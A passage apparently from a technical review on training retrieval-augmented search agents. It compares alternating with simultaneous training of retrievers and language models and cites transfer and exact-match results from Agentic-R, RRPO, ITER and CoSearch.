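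Taking turns is also more practical on limited hardware, because it requires keeping gradients in memory for only one model at a time instead of both. The advantage is larger if the document encoder is being trained, since a system that alternates can re-encode its collection once per round, while one that trains both models at once must re-encode repeatedly or work with an outdated index.

Engineers who expect to replace the language model have a reason to keep it frozen and train only the retriever or reranker. RRPO trained a reranker this way, and it also helped other models. A retriever trained in alternation with its agent can transfer too. The final Agentic-R retriever raised average exact match with two agents it had not trained with, from 41.7% to 43.6% for one and from 37.2% to 39.4% for the other. Nobody has run the same test on a retriever trained simultaneously with its agent,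 so it is unclear whether such a retriever would transfer less well.

The case for training both the retriever and the language model is stronger when searches are long. *ITER* (2026) points out that search agents often use retrievers built for stand-alone queries, even though each query an agent writes is one step in a longer search. Labels for those steps rarely exist, and retrievers trained on users' original questions may not suit them. In *Agentic-R*, a retriever trained on generator feedback for whole questions scored about the same with the final agent as the general-purpose E5 (41.78 against 41.74). Training on the agent's own queries raised the score to 45.00. *CoSearch*, which updates its ranker and agent together, gained only slightly over a fixed ranker. The two results are not comparable because the systems used different data, measures and starting points, and neither team trained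 the same agent both ways.
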